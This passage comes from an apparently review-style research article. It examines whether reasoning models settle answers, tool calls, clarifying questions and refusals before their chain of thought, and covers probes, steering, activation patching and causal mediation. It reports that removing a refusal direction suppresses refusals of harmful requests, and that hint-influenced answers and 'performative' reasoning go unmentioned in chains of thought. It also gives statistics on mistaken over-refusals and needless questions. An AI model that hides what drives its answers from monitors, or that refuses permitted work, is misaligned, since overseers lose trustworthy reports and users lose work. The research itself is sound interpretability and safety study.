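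The probe could therefore be detecting that a suitable tool exists. A stricter test would score the probe only on requests that none of the tools can fulfil. The model should never call a tool for these requests, so the probe would have to predict when the model calls one by mistake.

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing Before Saying* that a probe could predict, before the model had written a token, whether its chain of thought would succeed. The probe did better than a text classifier, but the classifier used only the tokens the model generated, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe predicts success better than the question's text alone would.

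### The dip during the reasoning

The tool-call probes got much worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. The probes before and after the reasoning agreed on more than 80% of the decisions, and some of the others may really have changed during the reasoning.

But a probe can also fail when the model still has the information. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. In one case with Qwen3-8B, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the guessing rate of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model could attend to the hint in the prompt at every step, but the state at the current token did not always hold the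 information in a form that the probe could read.

A probe that reads many tokens at once can avoid this problem. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at every point in their reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing. They succeeded with an *attention probe*, which learns a vector $q$ and uses it to take a weighted average of the states so far:

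$$\bar h = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}.$$

The probe then predicts the answer from $\bar h$. It can give a high weight to the few tokens where the answer is easy to read, wherever they are. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes each read one token, so their dip doesn't show that the models became less decided.

### Changing the answer

Cox and colleagues steered each model by adding $\alpha w$ to its states while it wrote, raising the strength $\alpha$ step by step to 20. They used questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also steered it with equal strength in random directions perpendicular to $w$.

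*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reported that steering flipped answers in more than half of cases. That figure means little alone, since guessing would flip about as many, and the perpendicular pushes did level off at around 50% as they got stronger. But at equal strength, pushes along the probe's direction flipped more answers than perpendicular ones in every combination of model and task. The gap was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because perpendicular pushes had less effect on these larger models.

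When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge the reasoning that led to it. They had predicted two kinds of fault. In *confabulation*, the model makes up a false premise that supports the answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about Messi was plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

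Cox and colleagues argue that a model must still be reasoning well to pick a falsehood that fits its conclusion. This is a fair point about the confabulations, but many responses were worse. In a random sample of 200, the judge labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as both and five as sound. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips at high strengths probably come from damaged reasoning. The judge was also somewhat inconsistent. When it judged the sample again, it gave 81.5% of the responses the same label.

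Esakkiraja and colleagues used the same method on tool calls, with the difference-in-means direction between cases with and without a call. The table shows how often steering changed whether the model called a tool, with 100 test cases for each direction. GLM-Z1-9B needed larger multiples of the difference-in-means vector on BFCL because its states there were much larger.

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
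|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true statements from false ones. This changed no decisions in either model, so the flips in the table don't come from disturbance in general and are unlikely to be chance variation between runs. But this control doesn't show what the tool-call direction represents. It could be an intention to call a tool or the belief that a suitable tool is available.

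One of their examples fits the second possibility. A user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it can't play music. With steering, it writes that the tool only adjusts the volume, concludes that this must be what the user needs, and sets the volume to 100. Steering may have changed how the model judged the tool, and that judgement may then have led to the call.

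Most of the induced calls came with this kind of weak justification. Two language models classified how the steered responses differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering induced a call from Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default settings or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the more common change was longer and more hesitant reasoning.

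### Where the steering acts

Both groups took their steering direction from states before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. The flips therefore don't show that the state before the reasoning had fixed the outcome. According to Cox and colleagues' description, they added the direction at constant strength, starting with the first token after the prompt, so they never changed the state at the last prompt token, which their probe had read. Esakkiraja and colleagues added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so they changed that state as well as the later ones.

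Steering of this kind can change an answer in at least three ways. If it acts at the end of the prompt, it can alter a decision stored there. It can change the model's written reasoning, which may then lead to a different answer. Or it can act at the very end of the response and favour one answer directly, regardless of the reasoning. Only the first would show that the model relies on a decision it made before the reasoning.

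Measuring the direction before the reasoning starts doesn't solve this problem. If the direction represents "this is implausible", adding it to a model's states throughout its reasoning should push the model towards judging a claim implausible, wherever researchers first measured the direction. They might have seen the same flips in the model's answers with a direction taken from the middle of newspaper articles.

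Esakkiraja and colleagues' own results suggest that the written reasoning affects the decision. Steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B responded without thinking first. At the highest strength, it induced a tool call in 29% of When2Call cases without thinking and 62% with thinking, and prevented one in 18% without thinking and 49% with thinking. If steering mainly changed a decision the model had already made, it should work about as well without thinking. Thinking gives steering many more tokens to act on, and lets the model write a justification that it then follows. The comparison is imperfect because a direction measured in one mode may fit the other less well.

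Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the push directly favouring an answer at the end, and that separating this part from the rest would require stopping the push before the final answer. But they argue that this concerns where the push acts, not what the direction represents. The direction comes only from states before the reasoning, it favours meaningful words, and pushing along it leads the model to invent premises that suit the new answer. They therefore claim to have found a meaningful direction that affects answers and is available before the reasoning, while "remaining agnostic about whether the intervention edits a pre-commitment mechanism per se".

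This narrower claim is reasonable, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the models' answers depend on what their state contained at the end of the prompt. We would also expect both kinds of faulty reasoning if steering took effect while the model was writing. When a false premise is followed by a matching conclusion, steering may have changed the text, which then changed the answer. Steering may have acted on the answer itself when the premises are true but the conclusion is wrong.

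The missing experiment is to push only at $t_0$ and let the model reason without further interference. If its answers flip more often than after an equally large push in a random direction, the state at the end of the prompt influences the answer. Pushing only during the reasoning in one run, and only at the final answer in another, would help to interpret the result. A single push is much weaker than hundreds, so researchers should estimate the probability of each answer from many samples and not just count flips. A failure to flip the answer would be harder to interpret, because later tokens can still attend to the unchanged words of the question.

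Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because the push at $t_0$ may change the opening words of the reasoning, which may then change the rest. Researchers could check this by keeping the original reasoning text after the push and measuring whether the probability of the answer still changes. The next section covers existing interventions at a single position for other behaviours.

Another possible place to intervene is earlier in the prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families encode how likely each option is to be correct along a direction in their activations, at the last few tokens of the option and the separator after it. Steering along this direction made the models argue for whichever option the steering favoured. Steering only at those tokens would avoid the problem, since the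 model processes them before it starts to reason.

### An early leaning that can be overridden

A model may also lean toward one answer at first and then choose another. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs with several versions of the prompt, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation 6 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came in runs where the model thought before answering.

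Jo looked for the leaning with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with walking and in 5 of 6 that ended with driving. On unrelated text, its reading was "walk" only 4 times out of 23. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

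The evidence is thin because there were only six runs and the oracle was unreliable. Even at the tokens that stated the answer "drive", it identified the answer in only three of the six runs. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. At the tokens that stated the answer in the walking runs, it was right in 11 of 16 runs when the question named the two options, but in only 2 when Jo asked an open question about what answer the model would give.

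These readings also come from within the written text. At the start of the response, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 6 of the 16 walking runs. Before the response begins, walking and driving runs with the same prompt share one state, so no method could tell them apart. For this kind of question, the prompt may set the odds at around nine to one, with the sampled reasoning determining which answer each run gives.

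Hints create a different kind of early leaning. Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model chooses the hinted option but would have chosen another without the hint. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets and left out responses that openly mentioned the hint. Before the reasoning began, probes at the last layer separated motivated responses from all others with an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the question set and the type of hint. These probes were non-linear and generally did better than linear ones.

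They also considered the harder case of telling whether a model that gives the hinted answer needed the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole chain of thought. But this task is closely related to judging whether the hint is correct, because a model that usually answers correctly would mostly have chosen a correct option anyway, while its agreement with a wrong one probably comes from the hint. A good text baseline would therefore try to answer the test question itself, but the study doesn't compare the probes with such a baseline. It leaves steering to future work.

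### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that need several steps. At regular points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer by using attention probes, by forcing the model to answer early, and by having a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

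Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step of the reasoning to the end. They also used the slopes of the two accuracy curves to measure how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. A value near zero means that both improve at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

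The monitor started predicting late partly because its instructions let it decline if the text did not yet indicate an answer, which discouraged it from solving the question itself. Gemini could presumably have answered many MMLU questions without the reasoning. So the gap shows that the reasoning hadn't yet stated the answer, not that the answer was hard to predict from the prompt.

Evidence from forecasting is mixed. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events. They compared its usual answers, given after reasoning, with those it gave when forced to answer without reasoning, sampling each ten times per question. The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two question sets from other sources. Agreement by chance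 should be rare because the questions were open-ended. Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence and raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main set.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning. But on a third of the main questions, the answer after reasoning differed from the one before it. Accuracy scores don't reflect this, because a model can switch from one wrong forecast to another. Some of these differences may be random, and checking how often two separate sets of reasoned answers agree would show how many.

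The model's uncertainty before reasoning predicted its accuracy. Sarfati and colleagues measured this uncertainty as the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ are the probabilities of the model's most likely forced answers. The entropy is zero when all the probability is on one answer. On the third of questions with the lowest entropy, accuracy was 54% without reasoning and 56% with it. On the third with the highest entropy, accuracy was 9% without reasoning and 13% with it. Unlike in GPQA-Diamond, the model often lacked the facts needed to answer these hard questions, and more reasoning could not supply them.

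Scalena and colleagues studied questions where reasoning does help. They define the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its forced answer. Zhang and colleagues' commitment time is similar, but it marks the start of a lasting preference. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to maths problems, the increase at the commitment boundary was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest increase.

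To test whether the text before the boundary matters more, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they altered 20% of those before it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because the runs with later changes kept all the correct reasoning before the boundary, while the runs with earlier changes had no later text that might have corrected the errors.

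The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the questions. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty. This can be true even though Boppana and colleagues found early answers on easy questions, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every response in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removes most of those questions.

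### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models are trained to solve problems through long chains of thought, so they may settle fewer answers in advance. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe still reached an AUROC above 0.9 on anachronisms, but it did considerably worse than in the other models on the remaining three tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than the perpendicular baseline on any task, including anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text of their reasoning and less on an early answer.

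Other results for the same model make this less clear. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict its tool calls before the reasoning, and the experiments on refusal showed that its refusals were also readable early on. Training for reasoning evidently doesn't remove every early signal. The type of decision also seems to matter, since recognising that a request is dangerous or that no tool fits may be easier than solving a logic puzzle.

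The failure to steer GPT-OSS-20B may be due to its architecture. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needs a different method. They changed many decisions by steering Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models.

Model size also complicates the comparison. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a probe could predict the answers of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 almost immediately. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it, the probe started near chance accuracy and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The larger model probably stores more of the facts, so it needs less reasoning to answer. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would have to compare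 the same model on the same questions before and after that training.

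## Replacing the state at the last prompt position

Activation patching avoids the main weakness of the steering experiments on yes-or-no answers and tool calls, because it changes the state at only one position and then lets the model write without further intervention.

### How a patch works

The method needs a *donor*, a prompt that the model refuses, and a *recipient*, a prompt that it answers. The donor could be the request for help with identity theft, and the recipient a request for a cake recipe. The experiment has four steps:

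1. Run the model on the donor and save its state at the last token, at one chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the recipient many times and record how often it refuses.
3. Run it on the recipient again, but put the donor's state in place of its own at the same token and layer. All higher layers then compute from the new state.
4. Let the model write many responses without further changes, and compare the refusal rate with that in step 2.

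The last token is usually the same in both prompts, so researchers can swap the two states without having to match up different words. They can also replace only part of a state. To set its component along a direction $d$ of length one to a value $c$, they compute

$$h' = h + (c - d \cdot h)\,d,$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged.

### Total, indirect and direct effects

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of changing the prompt into a part that passes through the chosen state and a part that goes round it. Let $x$ be the recipient, $x^*$ the donor, and $M(x)$ the state that the model normally has on prompt $x$ at the chosen position and layer. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the probability of refusal when the prompt is $x$ and the state is $m$. The three effects are

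$$\text{total} = Y(x^*, M(x^*)) - Y(x, M(x)),$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x, M(x)),$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x)).$$

The indirect effect comes from changing the state but keeping the recipient's prompt. The direct effect comes from changing the prompt but keeping the recipient's state. Suppose that sampling gives these refusal rates:

| | Recipient's state | Donor's state |
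|---|---|---|
| Recipient's prompt | 5% | 35% |
| Donor's prompt | 80% | 95% |

The total effect is 90 percentage points, the indirect effect 30 and the direct effect 75. The indirect and direct effects add up to more than 90 because in some runs either the donor's state or the donor's prompt alone would be enough to cause a refusal.

The indirect effect measures how far the donor's state *suffices* for refusal when the rest of the prompt is harmless. To find out whether the state is *needed*, researchers have to patch the recipient's state into the donor. In the example, this lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 80%. The 15-point drop equals the total effect minus the direct effect.

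One measure can be at its maximum while the other is zero. A model might refuse whenever a sign of danger appears in this state or elsewhere. The donor's state would then be fully sufficient for refusal, but removing it from the donor would change nothing, because the sign elsewhere would still trigger the refusal. If the model refused only when the sign appeared in both places, the state would be needed but would have no effect by itself. A patch in one direction therefore can't establish that a state is both sufficient and necessary for refusal. When a patch stops a refusal, the result can be described as showing either that the inserted state is sufficient for compliance or that the state it replaced was needed for refusal.

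### Three routes from the prompt to the text

The prompt can influence a response by three routes:

- *The first word.* The top-layer state at the last position sets the probabilities for the first word, and the rest of the text continues from that word.
- *The last position's stored keys and values.* Every later token can attend to them, whatever the first word was.
- *The rest of the prompt.* Later tokens can also attend directly to the keys and values stored at the user's words.

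A patch at the last position affects the response only through the first word and through that position's keys and values. Each layer computes its keys and values from the state that enters it, so a patch at layer 20, for example, changes only those from layer 21 upwards. The upper layers can also draw on the recipient's words again and partly undo the patch.

A patch to the output of the last layer changes no keys or values. It gives the recipient exactly the donor's probabilities for the first word, but the rest of the response depends on the recipient's prompt and that first word. If such a patch produces refusals, the experimenter could have got the same result by starting the response with the donor's first word.

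To separate a patch's internal effect from its effect through the text, researchers can force the patched and unpatched runs to start with the same words, such as "About your request:", and count the refusals in the continuations. Because the opening is the same, any remaining difference must have come through the last position's keys and values. In the example above, the patch raised the refusal rate from 5% to 35%. If the rates with the forced opening were 6% without the patch and 8% with it, the patch would have worked mostly by changing the opening words. If they were 6% and 30%, most of its effect would be internal.

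The opening has to allow either outcome, since after "I'm sorry, but I can't" both runs will probably refuse. It should also be something the model might write by itself, or the result may be weak evidence about its normal behaviour. Kazei's test with forced refusal openings, described earlier, followed similar logic.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, applied the same idea to whole responses, but studied a user's suggestion rather than refusal. They gave two small models accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added that the user thought the writer was. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Yet a search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 of Gemma's and 113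 of the DeepSeek model's mentioned the suggestion.

Im and colleagues then ran the model on the same finished responses after each version of the prompt and compared the next-word probabilities at every token. Since the text was identical, the differences could not come from anything the model had written. Swapping the states at the prompt's closing question and at filler tokens such as line breaks removed about 16% of the difference in Gemma and 19% in the DeepSeek model. Swapping the states at the same number of random tokens had a much smaller effect.

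So a prompt can keep influencing a response internally, even when the words stay the same. But these figures cover many positions, most of them within the response. The differences also include small changes in wording as well as changes in the verdict.

### Asking a question or acting

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, intervened only at the last prompt token. They gave an agent one-line tasks, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. The agent had to reply with "ACTION" and an item, or "ASK" and a question. Each task came in two versions with identical instructions, but the list made clear which item the user meant in only one of them.

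Zavattari and colleagues needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. Only five of the thirteen they considered qualified, and several of the others always asked or never did. Four of the five asked in 84% to 90% of clear cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked in 36%.

In the best layers, a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the model would ask, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. However, the models used greedy decoding, so the prompt fully determined each response. A text baseline using the prompt's words and some features of the list reached 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen2.5-3B. Zavattari and colleagues therefore gave little weight to the probe's accuracy and tested whether the model uses the probe's direction.

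They took cases in which the model asked unnecessarily and changed the state's component along the probe's direction. At the typical dose, they set that component to its average in cases where the model acted. At the exaggerated dose, they went past that average by the full distance between the two groups. They chose the layer using training cases and tested it once on new ones. The table shows how often the model switched from asking to acting.

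| Model | Depth of the layer | Typical dose | Exaggerated dose | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 20% | 97% | 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81% | 12% | 83% | 76 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 66% | 20% | 72% | 79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 55% | 16% | 95% | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 75% | 100% | 24 |

The high rates show that changing one component at one position can control the decision. But the exaggerated dose sets the component well beyond its average in cases where the model acts, so its effect is a poor guide to what the component normally does. The typical dose, a better guide, changed no more than a fifth of the decisions in four of the five models. Most of what makes those four models ask must lie in other parts of the state or reach the output by another route.

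Random directions flipped no decisions at these layers. This is a weak control, because the two groups have almost the same average along a random direction, so the same procedure barely moves the state. Zavattari and colleagues also tested the random directions only at the typical dose.

A second, more demanding control used the difference between the model's state when the prompt told it always to ask and its state when the prompt told it never to ask. At the typical dose, this direction flipped 5 of 74 decisions in Qwen, compared with 15 for the probe's direction. In Gemma it flipped all 76, compared with 9 for the probe's direction, even though that direction predicts Gemma's behaviour almost perfectly.

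The intervention can also be used to reduce mistakes. Zavattari and colleagues applied it to Qwen only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another indicated that the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 new cases each, mistakes fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions did not help.

### What the first word explains

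In this task, the first word of the reply gives the decision. Zavattari and colleagues' main test for a flip was whether "ACTION" became more likely than "ASK" as the first word. They then had the models write full replies to check that the flips were real. In Qwen, 95% of the replies named the right item, so the intervention had not damaged the model's ability to interpret the task.

Once the model has written "ACTION", it has to name an item, and it can find the right one by attending to the request and the list. The correct items therefore do not show that the state at the last position held a plan for the whole reply. Zavattari and colleagues did not force the same first word with and without the intervention, so their results do not separate the effect of the first word from that of the stored keys and values.

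Their closer look at Gemma suggests that the first word matters a lot. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a state as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary. Features related to choices and unclear situations helped predict whether the model would ask, but changing them flipped none of 78 decisions. Changing the ten features that best predicted the behaviour flipped seven. Changing the features that the probe's direction shared with the always-ask direction flipped four. Those shared features included some for words like "question" and "ask" and for the word "action".

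### A readable belief with no visible effect

In four of the five models, a second probe at the last token indicated a clear request almost as strongly when the model asked unnecessarily as when it acted. This suggests that these models did not ask because they had misread the request as ambiguous. Phi-4 was the exception, with states much closer to the boundary when it asked.

Zavattari and colleagues then changed this "belief" in Qwen and Gemma. Pushing it further towards "clear" stopped at most one of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. This is not very surprising, because the probe already indicated a clear request in those cases. Pushing the belief towards "ambiguous" in cases where the model had acted was a more informative test. It led to a question in none of 13 cases for Qwen and one of 12 for Gemma. With so few cases, the true rates could be as high as 23%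 and 35%.

These results make it unlikely that the belief at this position strongly controls the decision. But the belief became readable at lower layers than the decision did, and the model could still have used it there or at other tokens before the intervention.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a similar gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true. At the last prompt token, in layer 20, a probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then broke the state into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ has activity $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the score of a probe with weights $w$ is approximately

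$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing features from the state confirmed the difference. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that were high in both rankings, 13% of the answers changed, and when they removed 54, 27% changed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of the answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was narrower on statements not used in the ranking, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

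The title overstates the result. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model does use some of what the probe reads. Part of the failure comes from the ranking by $w \cdot d_i$, which ignores whether a feature is active, and removing a feature with $f_i = 0$ can't change anything. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as removing the entire direction.

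The probe also detects whether the statement is true, rather than what the model will answer. Despite its instructions, the model answered correctly 40% of the time, and in a sample of 800 statements it answered "True" to 710. A direction that tracks the truth would explain little of the variation in such answers, even if the model used it fully. Because the answer is again a single word, the experiment concerns only the first word of the response.

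### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse, and much of the research on refusal builds on this work. According to *COSMIC*, they computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts for each layer and each token after the user's instruction, then selected the one that worked best. Removing this direction from the model's states suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, so the direction was both needed and sufficient in the terms used above.

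Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, including the user's words and the response as the model wrote it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the state at the last prompt token was responsible for the result, even if the direction came from there.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. It had less effect on mistaken refusals, such as refusing to translate a sentence because its content is sensitive. In a direct comparison, mistaken refusals fell from 55% to 25%, while correct refusals fell from 65% to 20%. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied with the task.

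Later work has also complicated the idea of a single refusal direction, including Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, discussed earlier. Maskey and colleagues cite research that found the same direction in many languages, but also research that describes refusal as a cone spanned by several directions.

### Patching refusals at the last token

Maskey and colleagues also looked for individual attention heads that carry the refusal. They took one head's output at the final token of a prompt the model answered and inserted it into the run on a prompt the model refused. The most effective heads turned 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into answers. None of the 15 heads they tried changed any of 10 correct refusals, though ten cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. A head that could change a quarter of such refusals would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

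So no single head at this position seems to be necessary, but the position itself may still be important. Each head supplies a small part of the state, and if many heads contribute to a refusal, replacing one leaves the others in place. Maskey and colleagues also conclude that the refusal is spread over many components.

Replacing the entire state has a larger effect. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) took seven requests that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused and substituted states from closely related prompts that it did not refuse. Replacing the state at the last position removed the refusal in four or five cases, depending on the layer, while replacing the states at the last 22 tokens removed it in all seven. In most of these cases, the model needed the original state at the last position to refuse. In the others, information at nearby tokens was enough to sustain the refusal. The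 sample is tiny, and the patches were in the upper layers, where the first word of the response may account for much of the effect.

### False positives in the upper layers

*COSMIC* ran into this problem while searching for refusal directions. It tests each candidate direction using the model's states instead of its text. It adds the direction to the states for harmless prompts and checks whether the states at the first output token come to resemble those for harmful prompts. It also removes the direction from the states for harmful prompts and checks for the opposite change.

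In Llama 3.1 70B, candidate directions from four of the last five prompt tokens scored best when they came from around layers 25 to 35. For the last token, scores instead rose sharply in layers above that range. These last-token directions can appear effective in the model's internal activations without changing whether it refuses. *COSMIC* attributes the high scores to the last token's position right next to the first output token, where a change can briefly alter the upper layers without affecting the earlier layers in which the model evaluates the request.

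The three routes help explain this. A change at the last token in a high layer has a short path to the first word, but it leaves most of that position's keys and values untouched and doesn't alter the rest of the prompt. Any measure taken at the first word will therefore show a large effect, even if the model returns to the recipient's request one word later. The *COSMIC* method deals with this by discarding last-token candidates from layers above the range where the other tokens score best. Patching experiments can address it by judging complete responses and, where possible, forcing the opening words.

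The same problem affects the interpretation of layer-by-layer results. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They compared training on example responses, on examples with written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse responses. When they patched one layer at a time, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the effect peaked in the upper layers for every model and kind of training.

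When a patch includes the last position, its effect on the first word must approach the full effect near the top layer, because patching the top layer reproduces the donor's first-word probabilities exactly. A late peak would therefore appear even if the model had decided in much lower layers, so the peak does not show that the decision is made in the late layers.

Nguyen and colleagues' steering results also suggest that the layers with the largest patching effects are not the best places to change a response. In Gemma 2 9B trained with written reasoning, pushing the state towards refusal at the five layers with the largest effects reduced harmful compliance by 5.8 percentage points. The same push at lower layers, where the refusal direction was largest relative to the state, reduced it by 18.8 points. This may be partly because states grow from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size is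 relatively weaker at higher layers.

### The last token compared with earlier ones

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the last token with the rest of the prompt. They used pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". For each token, they copied the states in three neighbouring layers from the run on the refused prompt into the run on the harmless one, then checked whether the model refused.

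Patches before the changed word had no effect, as expected, because the model's states there are identical in both prompts. Patches at the word itself often caused a refusal. Patches at the tokens just after it, such as the question mark, also often caused one, but only from the middle layers on. The effect then weakened towards the end of the prompt and partly recovered at the last token.

In a further test with 160 pairs, patching the token right after the harmful word made Llama 3.2 3B refuse in more than 60% of cases at the best layers. Patching the last token made it refuse in about 30%. When Hu and colleagues patched six tokens at a time, patching the end of the prompt worked slightly better than patching the region after the harmful word, but the two regions overlapped in this test because the prompts were so short.

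Hu and colleagues conclude that the last token carries a weakened version of the refusal signal, and that the model builds the refusal right after it reads the harmful word. But the comparison is uneven. All later prompt tokens, including the last one, can attend to a token patched in the middle of the prompt, so that patch can affect the response by all three routes. A patch at the last token leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, and the model still finds the word "cake" there. An earlier patch could therefore have a larger effect even if every normal refusal depended on the state at the last position.

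The 30% result shows that the last token's state can cause a refusal even when the prompt as a whole favors answering. But this state usually isn't enough by itself, at least when the patch covers only three layers.

Some patches with other success rates changed the rest of the response but not its first word. In Qwen2.5-3B, refusals typically began with "I'm sorry", but these patches made the model write "I'm happy" and go on to help. A measure based only on the first word would have counted these responses as refusals. Hu and colleagues avoided this by checking what the model wrote next.

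Patches after the harmful word may also succeed for another reason. The donor's state at the question mark probably holds information about the word "bomb", which the model has just read. Copying that state may transfer the topic of the request, and the model may then compute a refusal from the topic at later tokens, as usual. In that case, the patch would have transferred the reason for refusing rather than a decision to refuse.

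## How minimal pairs mix the changed word with the intention

A state copied from a prompt about a bomb can represent the topic of the request, a decision to refuse it, or both. Every experiment built on minimal pairs has this ambiguity, because the word that changes the model's behaviour is itself represented in the model's state.

Researchers use minimal pairs because a probe trained on unrelated prompts may succeed by detecting their length, style or source. "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" differ in a single word, so any difference between their later states must come from that word. Subtracting one state from the other removes whatever the prompts have in common but leaves everything the word caused, including a record of the word itself and any preparation for a refusal. Below, "intention" means the part of the state that varies with the coming behaviour.

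### Two effects in one difference

As a first approximation, the state at the pre-response position is a sum of three parts,

$$h = c + u_{\text{word}} + v_{\text{intention}},$$

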